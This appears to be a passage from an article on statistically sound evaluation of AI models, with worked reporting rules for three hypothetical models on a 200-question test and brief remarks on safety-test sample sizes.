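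A rule like this can still work after individual tests saturate, but it requires a scale with evenly spaced units. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold falls inside that range, so the estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed it, and uneven units like those Fithian found would add uncertainty.

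### A procedure for models A, B and C

Before testing, the evaluator writes down two rules. A model counts as better than random guessing only if it gets at least 61 of 200 answers right. The evaluator reports AUROC or looks for patterns in the errors only if the model has at least 40 right and 40 wrong answers. The minimum of 40 is a compromise, since with 40 errors in 200 answers, confidence unrelated to correctness would still usually give an AUROC anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

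After the test, the evaluator checks for unreadable replies, refusals and a tendency to choose the same answer letter. If the checks find none of these problems, the results look like this.

| Model | Report | Withhold | Run next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 of 200 right, which is not clearly better than guessing | That A knows nothing, that its confidence is useless, or that it has a specific weakness | The same questions without options, then an easier test |
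| B | 65% accuracy, ECE, AUROC, and the Brier score with its baseline of 0.228 | That its weakness on the order of events is confirmed | New questions about the order of events |
| C | 198 of 200 right, with a true error rate of 0.1% to 3.6% | AUROC, "solved", and any ranking against models with nearly equal scores | Variants of the two questions it missed, then a harder test |

A has enough right and wrong answers for the evaluator to publish an AUROC, but the number needs a note that perfect self-knowledge might produce only 0.55. Removing the answer options helps to explain the low score. If A then gets about five of the 200 questions right, lack of knowledge is the most likely explanation. If it gets 50 right, something about the options or the prompt was lowering its score.

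B's results support the most claims, but the evaluator noticed B's weakness in the same answers that would be used as evidence for it. A fair test would mix a hundred new questions about the order of events with a hundred on other topics.

The report can give C's ECE and Brier score next to its accuracy, but not as evidence that C's confidence is lower on its wrong answers. The harder test should be one on which C scores around 65%, which would give about 70 errors in 200 questions. The evaluator should choose the questions using other models' results, not C's failures.

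The evaluator can report that C is more accurate than B and that B is more accurate than A, since both gaps are far too large to be luck. They can't tell whether C judges its own answers better than B does until both have taken the harder test. B should also take A's easier test, so that its results on the two tests can link all three models on one scale.

If the 200 questions were a safety test, the evaluator would need different rules. If they tested dangerous knowledge, the evaluator could not call A safe based on its 27% score without also trying stronger prompting and free-text questions and still finding no such knowledge. If they were harmful requests and C gave two harmful replies, the evaluator would report both replies in full and not claim a failure rate below 3.6%. To support a claim of less than 0.1%, a corrected version of C would have to answer about 3,000 new requests without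 a harmful reply.
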